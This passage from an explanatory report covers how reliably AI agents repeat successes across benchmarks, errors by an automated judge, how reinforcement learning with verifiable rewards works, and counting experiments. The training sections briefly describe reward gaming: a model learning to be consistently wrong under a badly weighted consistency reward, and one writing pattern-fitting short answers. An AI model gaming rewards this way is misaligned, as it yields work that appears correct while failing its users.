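| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
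| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

The most accurate models were also the most likely to repeat a success. But averaged over harnesses and effort levels, none of the 12 models completed more than half of the tasks in all three attempts.

### Where GPT-6 Astra's failures fall

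GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks. This figure, its accuracy and its pass^3 together determine how many tasks it completed three times, twice, once or never. The last column shows the results expected if every task had the same 62.5% chance of success.

| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | Equal chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |
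| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |

If the model were equally likely to succeed on every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on about 95% of tasks and all three times on about 24%. The actual figures are much closer together because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It failed all three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks, compared with the expected one in 20.

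Results varied between attempts on another 26.3% of tasks. The harness and effort level were the same for all three attempts, so neither can explain the variation. Three attempts are also too few to reveal all of it. A model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time, so with more attempts the model would eventually fail some of the tasks it completed all three times.

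A trial run is therefore informative but not conclusive. The figures imply that GPT-6 Astra's second attempt at a task succeeds about 86% of the time if the first succeeded, and about 23% of the time if the first failed. Agent A from the earlier example, which has the same chance on every task, would do equally well in both cases. Agent B, which always repeats its first result, would score 100% after a success and 0% after a failure. GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent B, but a person who approves it for a task after one success should still expect it to fail about one time in seven.

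### Harness and reasoning effort

Pass rates depended far more on the model than on the harness. Differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation, and differences between harnesses for 0.36%. The test included some very weak models, which makes the model's share look larger. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

The choice of harness can still make a large difference to how one model performs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes, an open-source harness, but 53.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% in a harness called Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, where 18.9% of its attempts left no files. Many of those failures may be due to a poor fit between the model and the software rather than bad judgement about the task.

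Eleven of the 12 models scored higher at their highest effort level than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved most, from 29.8% to 48.9%, while the three leading models gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 60.4% to 56.3%, and about three quarters of that drop came from its results in Pi. The pass^3 figures are averages over the effort levels, so they do not show whether extra reasoning makes a model more consistent as well as more accurate.

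Retrying with a cheaper model is another option when results are easy to check and failed attempts do no damage. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Sol cost an estimated $0.19, compared with $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra, so three attempts with Sol cost about half as much as one with Astra.

### Errors by the automatic judge

GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and ordinary test programs graded the other ten. To check the model's grading, Koc and colleagues took a sample of its decisions, each on a single criterion, and had people grade the same criteria without seeing its verdicts. Their grades matched the model's on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%). They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 10 of 17 fails.

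Wrong fails lower the pass rate, because one failed criterion fails the whole attempt, and wrong passes raise it. The more criteria an attempt has, the more likely it is to contain a wrong pass. If 6% of passes on single criteria are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 39% of passing attempts with eight criteria contain at least one. Koc and colleagues did not get human verdicts on whole attempts, so the net effect is unknown.

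The judge is also inconsistent. When it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's results may therefore come from the grading, and its true pass^3 could be higher than 48.8%.

The study also has possible conflicts of interest. GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the models tested, and several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses. The results show no obvious favouritism, as GPT-6.1 Sol came third and OpenClaw's average was only 0.01 points higher than Pi's. But the top three models were 1.1 points apart, so a small bias in the judge could have changed their order.

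### Reliability over two years of models

ShellBench covers one month, so it cannot show whether agents are becoming more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning.

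Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench because the agent has a fixed set of tools and a simulated database. On GAIA, it must use the open web, where there are many more ways to go wrong.

Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts end the same way, was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar types of actions in each attempt but performed them in different orders. Their use of time and computing resources also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

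Newer agents may be better at succeeding every time even if their consistency scores are low. The metric scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success, so an agent that improves from a 20% to an 80% chance of success on each task has an outcome consistency of 0.36 both before and after. Its chance of succeeding at a task five times in five attempts rises from 0.03% to 33%.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. But a weak model can also get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time, which complicates the comparison.

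### Paraphrases, tool faults and harder tasks

Agents coped better with tool failures and format changes than with rewording of their tasks. When the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, or changed how tools named and formatted their data, most models were almost as accurate as before. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the paraphrased τ-bench tasks, but several lost a lot on the GAIA ones.

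Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom the agent has. A reworded refund request still leads to one of a few possible actions, but a reworded research question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the results. Some of the loss may also come from the paraphrases, because a small change to a precisely worded question can alter its meaning. The good results on technical faults are also limited, because the researchers tested only some of the disruptions that agents meet in real use.

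GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, from simple lookups to work that requires coordinating several tools. Consistency rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others. One might have expected it to be lowest at the middle level, with agents nearly always succeeding on easy tasks and nearly always failing on hard ones. The researchers think consistency probably rose because some models failed hard tasks every time. Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on harder tasks, and for most models costs became less predictable. Difficulty had little effect on how well agents coped with tool faults.

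Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. They were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or better at predicting their own success on GAIA. The 15 models also differ in age, size and developer, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and that other harnesses might have given quite different results. The ShellBench results suggest that the choice of harness matters more for particular models than for the overall trend. The researchers also describe their choice of metrics as subjective. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes accuracy on τ-bench by almost four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

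### Computer tasks on a Mac

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. One task was to create a calendar and add three events to it. Programs checked the final state of the computer, so the scores did not depend on a judge that might be inconsistent. The table shows the results for two models in the OpenClaw harness.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
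|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| At least one success in four | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Four successes in four | 58.6% | 38.5% |
| Mixed results | 26.6% | 44.3% |

The two models could complete about the same share of tasks at least once, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much more dependable. If it had had the same 73.7% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded at least once in four attempts on 99.5% of tasks and all four times on 29.5%. Its actual results differed from these figures, so its failures were also concentrated in certain tasks.

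Fu and colleagues made four versions of each of 169 basic tasks by changing details such as names and dates and rewording the instructions. Each of the four attempts at a task probably used a different version, because all the published scores for four attempts correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169. If so, the mixed results reflect both variation between runs and sensitivity to wording and detail.

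The harness made a large difference on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.2% of tasks when it could use only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, compared with 73.7% in OpenClaw, which adds a command line and a library of ready-made skills. On tasks that the library did not cover, it passed only 45.6% in OpenClaw. ShellBench probably found a smaller effect because all five of its harnesses gave the agent a terminal and tools.

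Working from screenshots does not always lead to low scores. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a later model passed 69.2% of the same tasks using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The model's developers ran the test themselves, on physical Macs instead of the simulated ones Fu and colleagues used, and published no score for repeated attempts.

### Meeting every requirement in long projects

Scores are much lower on long professional projects, where the work must meet many requirements at once. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated multi-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Agents have to search hundreds of emails, chat messages and documents to produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) reports that the best model in June, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on 3% of tasks.

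A model that scores 3% may still have done useful work on the tasks it failed. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 70% of the time, it would meet all ten only 2.8% of the time. The 3% comes from single attempts, so it measures accuracy under a strict standard, not how consistently the model performs across attempts. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work with the same all-or-nothing rule, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2% of tasks when the test launched.

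Newer models have since taken the lead on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first by Elo rating, which compares models with each other and doesn't measure how many tasks meet every criterion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came ninth of 12 on ShellBench, partly because its score there includes low-effort attempts. A high rank on one kind of office work is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does on another.

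### The errors of stronger and weaker models

On AA-Briefcase, weaker models most often failed by missing relevant files, or by submitting unusable documents or nothing at all. Stronger models more often submitted finished work that left out some requirements, including ones that appeared only in the source files. A user will notice a missing document immediately, but may need to read the source files to notice a missing requirement. Incorrect or unfinished analysis was common at every level of capability.

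Stronger models also get further before they fail. In MacAgentBench, tasks that involve several applications have intermediate goals, four on average. On the tasks it failed in OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 still met about 31% of these goals, compared with about 17% for Qwen3VL-32B, a smaller open model. (These figures follow from the published pass rates and average scores.)

In ShellBench, stronger and weaker models differed more in how many errors they made than in the type of error. When Koc and colleagues rescored the attempts without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the weakest models, rose from 21.1% to 44.6%. DeepSeek gained more points, but about a third of each model's failures were due only to these criteria.

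Stronger models broke fewer safety rules, with some exceptions. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra failed a safety criterion in 9.4% of attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4%, but Gemini 4 Carbon, the fourth most accurate model, did so in 20.6%. Rabanser and colleagues also found far fewer violations among the newest models on τ-bench. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common type of violation for all models.

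Some of the safety failures in ShellBench are omissions. The most frequent one among the tasks chosen for public release was failing to arrange cover for a child's school pickup, and an answer that did not mention the pickup also failed. Other safety failures could cost the user money. On a freight billing task, 40.3% of attempts recommended paying a charge twice or paying the wrong amount. Across the whole test, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion, so checking only correctness would have missed these failures.

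## What reasoning training changes in a model

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers after a long chain of thought. Researchers usually call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check the answers. In Rabanser and colleagues' comparison, reasoning models were not significantly more consistent than other models on airline tasks, even though this training rewards them for being right more often. How the training works helps explain why it could make a model much more dependable on some tasks and barely more dependable on others.

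### How the training works

The training program takes a problem with a known answer and has the model write several chains of thought for it, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each chain a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that chains whose reward is above the group's average become more probable and the others less probable. It repeats this for thousands of problems.

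In a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the size of each adjustment depends on the chain's group-relative advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of chain i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight chains are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct chain has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Most versions also limit how much a single update can change the model.

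*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) explains that every token in a reasoning chain gets the same advantage. When a chain reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, training therefore reinforces that step along with the correct ones.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers still favors valid reasoning on average. If 30% of a model's reasoning chains are valid, and valid chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and invalid ones 20%, the average reward is 0.41. Valid chains receive more than this on average and invalid ones less, so training makes valid reasoning more common. But about a third of the rewarded chains in this example are invalid, so training also reinforces a good deal of invalid reasoning.

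### Three comparisons that studies call "reasoning"

Studies that report an effect of "reasoning" may have compared quite different things.

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show about the training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before and after reasoning training | The model's parameters | The effect of the training itself, if the prompts and sampling settings are the same |
| A trained model with reasoning off and on | Whether it writes a chain before answering | How much the trained model gains from writing a chain, but not how the training changed its direct answers |
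| A trained model at low and high reasoning effort | How much it writes | Whether additional reasoning helps, but not what the training contributed |

Sinha and colleagues switched reasoning on in the Qwen3 models, and the ShellBench researchers varied reasoning effort. Neither experiment included a model without reasoning training. Rabanser and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models, but the models also differed in age, size and developer.

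The best evidence about reasoning training comes from comparing a model before and after it, which requires access to both versions. Most such studies therefore use small open models, and their results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. The model before reasoning training, called the base model, can usually write a chain of thought too, so these studies measure how training changes written reasoning, not how much writing out steps helps compared with answering directly.

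### From sometimes right to usually right

Reasoning training should make a model more reliable on problems it already solves some of the time. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, the training can reinforce the correct chains of reasoning and suppress the wrong ones. Because the model could already solve the problem, the whole gain is in reliability. Raising the success rate from 50% to 95% raises the chance of five successes in five attempts from 3% to 77%.

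Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, provide figures that allow a direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and sampled 256 answers to each test problem before and after training. They report accuracy and the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds. Subtracting that chance from twice the accuracy gives the probability that both attempts succeed. The next table shows the results for MATH-500, a set of competition problems similar to the training problems, and for the much harder AIME 2025.

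| | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after GRPO | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| Two successes in two | 52.8% | 73.3% | 3.4% | 6.5% |
| Second success after a first | 82% | 95% | 46% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| At least one success in 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

After reasoning training, the model was much more likely to solve a problem again once it had solved it, on both MATH-500 and AIME. Outcome consistency rose only on MATH-500. It was already high on AIME because the untrained model failed about 93% of its attempts, and repeated failure counts as consistent.

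Part of the gain in accuracy may have little to do with reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a checker that compares final answers can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. A model can therefore earn more reward by formatting its answers better. Chen and colleagues used a lenient checker to reduce this problem, but still attribute some of the early gains to better formatting and instruction following.

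In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show one way a model can become more dependable without learning a new method. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations and were suited to working forwards, while others asked for the starting number and were suited to working backwards.

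The researchers first taught the model both methods, but paired them with problems at random. It got only about 80% of short problems right because it often picked the unsuitable method. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, it matched the method to the problem and got at least 95% right. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. The training also made the model better at carrying out the methods, but most of the improvement came from choosing the right one.

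### Whether the training adds new abilities

The best-known challenge to reasoning training is over whether it helps models solve problems they could not already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after training on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

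Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. If a base model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers that 1% to zero, overall accuracy barely changes, but the model can no longer solve the problem. Yue and colleagues found that after training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had low rates, and more had a rate of zero.

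They also found that the base models were already likely to write the reasoning chains that the trained models produced. They concluded that the training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but does not give it new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from chains written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems the weaker model could solve.

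This result is more encouraging for reliability than it first appears, because the trained model behaves more like agent B, whose results never vary on a given task, than the base model does. That suits a user who needs the first answer to be right, but not one who can check hundreds of attempts automatically.

One reply is that many of the base models' successes were lucky. When Wen and colleagues counted an answer only if its chain of thought was also valid, they found that training helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the chains, although they checked its reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues had themselves inspected chains for 25 very hard problems that the base model had solved in one test, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them. They found the same pattern on coding problems, where a correct answer is hard to guess because it must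 pass a set of tests. Luck therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the base models' success with many attempts.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises another reply, that the training needs more time and less familiar tasks to produce new solutions. More time alone does not seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues trained their model for 20 rounds on the same set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, its average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In *BroRL* (2025), a model stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. Further training with 16 chains per problem eventually made it worse, but with 512 it improved again.

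Work from 2026 suggests that training can add some abilities while removing others. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems for which none of eight sampled reasoning chains was correct, the model solved more problems than the base model on difficult tests. The base model may have been able to solve some of the problems it failed 256 times, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail that many times in a row about 77% of the time.

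Getting better at single steps can also let a model solve longer problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed 128 times in a row, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight. This can happen because the chances of getting each step right multiply over a long task. If a model improves from 30% to 70% on each step, without learning any new kind of step, its chance of completing five steps rises from 0.24% to 17%.

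Skills do not always combine so easily. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on two mathematical skills separately gave large gains on each but little on problems that needed both. Longer problems in the algebra experiment only required a sequence of practised operations, whereas the combined problems in *OMEGA* may also require working out how the skills fit together. Training on combinations directly appears to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 73.7% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 46.4% after ordinary training.

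What a model can already do before reasoning training may explain why the studies disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built very small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models first learned problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Further training with rewards made them more accurate on problems of that size but did not increase the number they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Training with rewards on problems with 11 to 14 operations did raise the share of harder problems they could solve, by up to 42 percentage points. The models learned little from problems far beyond their ability, because they almost never produced a correct chain of reasoning to reinforce.

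Results from programming and agent tasks fit this explanation, since base models may have had less practice with them than with standard mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that training a model to write solutions to competitive programming problems raised the share it solved within 256 attempts from 57–59% at earlier stages to about 73%. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16.

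The evidence therefore no longer supports the broad claim that reasoning training never adds abilities. The evidence that it improves first-attempt success is much stronger, and neither side of the dispute denies that improvement.

### How written steps help

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a chain of thought lets it spread a problem over many tokens. It can write down an intermediate result and read it back later. For example, when Sato asked GPT-5.2 for 127 × 82 and allowed no working, it answered 10,314. With working, a model could split the problem into much easier parts by writing that 127 × 80 is 10,160 and 127 × 2 is 254, then add them to get the correct answer, 10,414.

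Written steps also make it possible to check an answer. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. The digits of 127 add up to 10, as do those of 82, so both numbers leave a remainder of 1, and their product must too. The digits of 10,314 add up to 9, which leaves no remainder, so 10,314 can't be the product of 127 and 82.

A model that finds a mistake can abandon its approach and start again. If each approach works 60% of the time and the model notices 80% of its failures, trying a second approach when it notices a failure raises its overall success rate from 60% to 79%, assuming it never abandons an approach that was working.

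Reasoning training tends to make chains of thought longer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that during one model's training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 68% to 80% and the average answer grew to more than 20,000 tokens. Because accuracy and length rose together, this does not show how much of the gain came from the extra length.

It is less clear whether training makes a model better at recognising mistakes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic errors in a 1-billion-parameter model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, even though the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The model might still have learned to make better use of the same information, and a larger model might behave differently.

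### Why simple tasks may benefit less

GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every chain gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this happens even if all the chains are wrong. It also happens when they are all right, as is usual on easy problems. The next table shows how often a group of eight independent chains contains both right and wrong answers.

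| Success rate on the problem | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

A problem the model gets right 99% of the time therefore produces a learning signal in about one group in 13. The rare mistake gets a large penalty, −2.65 if it is the only one in its group, which partly makes up for how seldom the problem produces a signal. But errors that rarely appear in training may matter a great deal to a business that runs a simple task thousands of times.

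Developers also have reasons to leave easy problems out. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails on one attempt but can solve in several, which is a sensible use of computing time if the goal is to solve harder problems. Chen and colleagues' method, which concentrates on problems the model rarely or never solves, preserved more of the base model's range than GRPO, but its accuracy was lower on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems (37.1% compared with 39.6%).

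Simple skills can get worse during training. Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models improved overall but lost accuracy on some single operations they had previously mastered. The Qwen models mostly avoided these losses. Training maximises the average reward, so a large gain on weak skills can outweigh a small loss on strong ones.

Misreading questions limits how much a model gains from better reasoning. Suppose a model misreads 2% of questions and never notices. On a hard task, training cuts its reasoning errors from 20% to 5%, so its total failure rate drops by about two thirds, from 21.6% to 6.9%. On a simple task, training cuts reasoning errors by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.25%, but total failures drop by only a quarter, from 3.0% to 2.2%. Similarly, if a model counts five mugs in an image of six, careful arithmetic will not correct the answer. This may be why more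 reasoning helped less with images than with text on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions.

Extra steps can also introduce errors. If a model answers a simple question correctly 99.9% of the time without reasoning, a chain of 50 steps, each with a 0.01% chance of an uncorrected mistake, would lower its accuracy to about 99.5%. The same risk would be well worth taking on a hard question, where a direct answer is usually wrong.

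### Training for consistency itself

Ordinary reasoning training rewards each answer separately, so a model gets no extra reward for answering two versions of a question the same way. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adds a reward for consistency, meant for models whose choice depends on the order of the options. When a model judges between two options, the training program presents them in both orders. Each answer gets +1 or −1 for correctness and a further +λ or −λ depending on whether the two answers agree, where λ is a weight the developer sets. Smaller terms, of 0.1 and 0.3, cover length and format.

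The weight λ matters because a model can also agree with itself by being wrong twice. Ignoring the smaller terms, two matching wrong answers receive a total reward of −2 + 2λ, while one right and one wrong answer receive −2λ. If λ is more than one half, the model gets more reward for being wrong in both orders than for being right in one. Two right answers always get the most reward, but a model that cannot yet find them would learn to be consistently wrong. Evaluations of such a method should therefore measure accuracy as well as agreement.

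A badly designed consistency reward can also reduce accuracy. *CLARity* (2025) studies a different kind of consistency, within a model's reasoning. With a simple version of its reward that looked for fixed patterns of text, accuracy on the validation set dropped by 11.4%, and the model wrote shorter responses that fitted the patterns instead of reasoning more carefully.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding agreement between what a model does and how it explains its behaviour. Developers can adjust the behaviour, the explanations or both. Adjusting only the explanations could help people predict what the model will do, including when it will fail, but would leave its error rate unchanged.

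## Whether reasoning narrows the gap: the experiments

The hope that reasoning will close the gap between hard and simple tasks rests on a short argument:

1. Reasoning raises success on hard tasks.
2. Reasoning also raises success on simple tasks, to a level at least as close to 100%.
3. Therefore the gap closes.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may be less useful than it sounds. Suppose an assistant handles 900 simple requests and 100 hard ones a week, and reasoning raises its success from 50% to 90% on the hard ones and from 97% to 98% on the simple ones. Errors on hard requests fall from 50 to 10, and errors on simple ones from 27 to 18. Simple requests then account for 64% of errors, up from 35%, and people are least likely to check the answers to those requests. So it matters to the user how close success on simple tasks gets to 100%, whatever happens on hard ones.

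The evidence for the premise about hard tasks is fairly good. For example, after training, Chen and colleagues' small mathematics model was more accurate even on the difficult AIME 2025 problems. The premise about simple tasks is more doubtful, and few of the relevant experiments compare a model before and after training. Most switch reasoning on and off in a trained model, or change how much it reasons.

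### More effort on elementary questions

Kelly and colleagues varied reasoning effort on the elementary questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. According to press accounts of their report, moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its score by 17.4 points overall, 42.4 in mathematics and algorithms, and 3.1 in vision.

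The mathematics and algorithms group includes simple sums and changing symbols by a strict rule, but also following formatting instructions that go against the model's usual way of answering. These three categories have only 24 families of questions in total, so a few families can change the group's score by many points.

A gain of 42 points may also reflect a small improvement in the accuracy of each answer. The test's main score requires 16 right answers in a row, so if errors were independent, an increase in accuracy per answer from 95% to 99% would raise the score from 44% to 85%, a gain of 41 points. If the press figures refer to the main score, they are compatible with a model that was already right most of the time at low effort and became much more dependable at high effort.

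That is good evidence for the premise about simple tasks, but only for text. Vision accounts for 73% of the wrong answers on the test, and those would remain even if reasoning removed every other error. The figures also cover only one model, and the benefit did not extend to everyday agent work. On ShellBench, Gemini 4 Carbon scored about four points lower at its highest effort level than at its lowest.

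### How far models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 77 models a task that needs no knowledge, with reasoning switched on and off. The model must count a row of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, without using tools. They tested every length once, in ascending order, and recorded whether the answer was exactly right.

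They define a model's counting capacity as the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. To find it, they try every possible cut τ in the record and choose the one that maximises

L(τ) = p₁ᵃ (1 − p₁)ᵇ × p₂ᶜ (1 − p₂)ᵈ

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong answers up to the cut, and c and d are the same counts beyond it. The success rate p₁ must be above one half and p₂ below it. The researchers accept a cut only if two success rates fit the record clearly better than one.

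Suppose a model counts correctly at every length up to 40 except 17 and 33, but only at length 44 from 41 to 60. The best cut is at 40, with 38 of 40 answers right up to that length and one of 20 right beyond it, so the counting capacity is 40. Sato's zero-error horizon, which ends at the first mistake, would be 16.

Dai and Fan measured 205 models and found a median capacity of 50 items and a maximum of 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about one tenth as long as the capacity, or around five items for the median model. Between the oldest and newest groups of models, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can take in at once grew about 80-fold. Most adults could count 50 letters in about a minute, so for half of the models, accuracy collapsed at or below a length that qualifies as a simple task. Counting 600 letters requires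 no more skill but takes too long to qualify as simple.

Turning on reasoning did not change the median capacity of the 77 models, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens. Some models' capacity did change a lot. Among six open models that the researchers studied more closely, reasoning raised the capacity of two by 64% and 113%, left two unchanged and lowered one by 40%. The last model tended to recount the items in groups until it ran out of space.

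Running out of space could have hidden a benefit in other models too, so Dai and Fan gave four times as much space to the 16 reasoning models that had run out. Those models' capacity rose by a median of about a dozen items, but the median difference across all 77 models rose only from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 new measurements still gave only a bound on capacity, so the check is inconclusive for those ten models.

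Reasoning could reduce errors on short rows even if counting capacity stays the same. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip rather than the collapse. If reasoning made such slips rarer without changing where the collapse occurs, the study's main measure would not show it. The slips matter more than the collapse to someone who needs a model to count 20 items correctly every time.

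Counting capacity also depends on the symbols used. One leading model could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only 19 with section signs. Changing the separator would hardly affect a person's ability to count. Still, the ranking of models stayed mostly the same across 11 such variations, and differences between models explained about 77% of the variation in capacity.

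### Why writing helps a model track objects but not count

Dai and Fan's explanation is that written reasoning works like an external memory, and a note is useful only if the model can match it to the part of the text it refers to. They compared counting with an object-tracking task, in which four objects go through a series of swaps. Suppose a coin is in the red box and a key is in the blue one, and the first instruction is to swap the coin and the key. The model can write "after swap 1, the key is in the red box", find the second instruction, and continue from there.

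A similar note does not help when the items are identical. If the model writes "20 so far", nothing in the row indicates which letter was the twentieth. A person would put a pencil mark on the page, but the model cannot mark the text it has received.

The results fit this explanation well. With reasoning on, 12 of 13 models could follow longer histories of swaps. Their median tracking capacity rose 4.6-fold, while their counting capacity rose only 1.07-fold.

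An experiment on one open model with 26 billion parameters provides more direct evidence. The researchers replaced part of the model's internal activity for the last swap with activity from a different history, but left the text unchanged. When the model had to answer at once, its answers shifted towards the objects' locations in the other history. When it could reason first, it recovered from the change in 38 of 39 cases by rereading the text, which contained everything it needed.

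Models also make mistakes when copying long rows, so copying the row with a number beside each item may not solve the counting problem. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the row exactly into a tool call, and each began to make mistakes after a few hundred items. If an agent has to retype a long row before passing it to a counting program, the program may therefore count an inaccurate copy. The harness can avoid this by giving the program the original file.

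This distinction also helps explain why the counting study is consistent with the gains on *Humanity's First Exam*. Many questions about rules and symbols involve distinct words, letters or numbers, so the model can write down each intermediate result and find its place again. Another reason is that *Humanity's First Exam* measures how often a model gets short questions right, while counting capacity is the length at which it stops counting correctly. More reasoning can improve exam scores without changing counting capacity.

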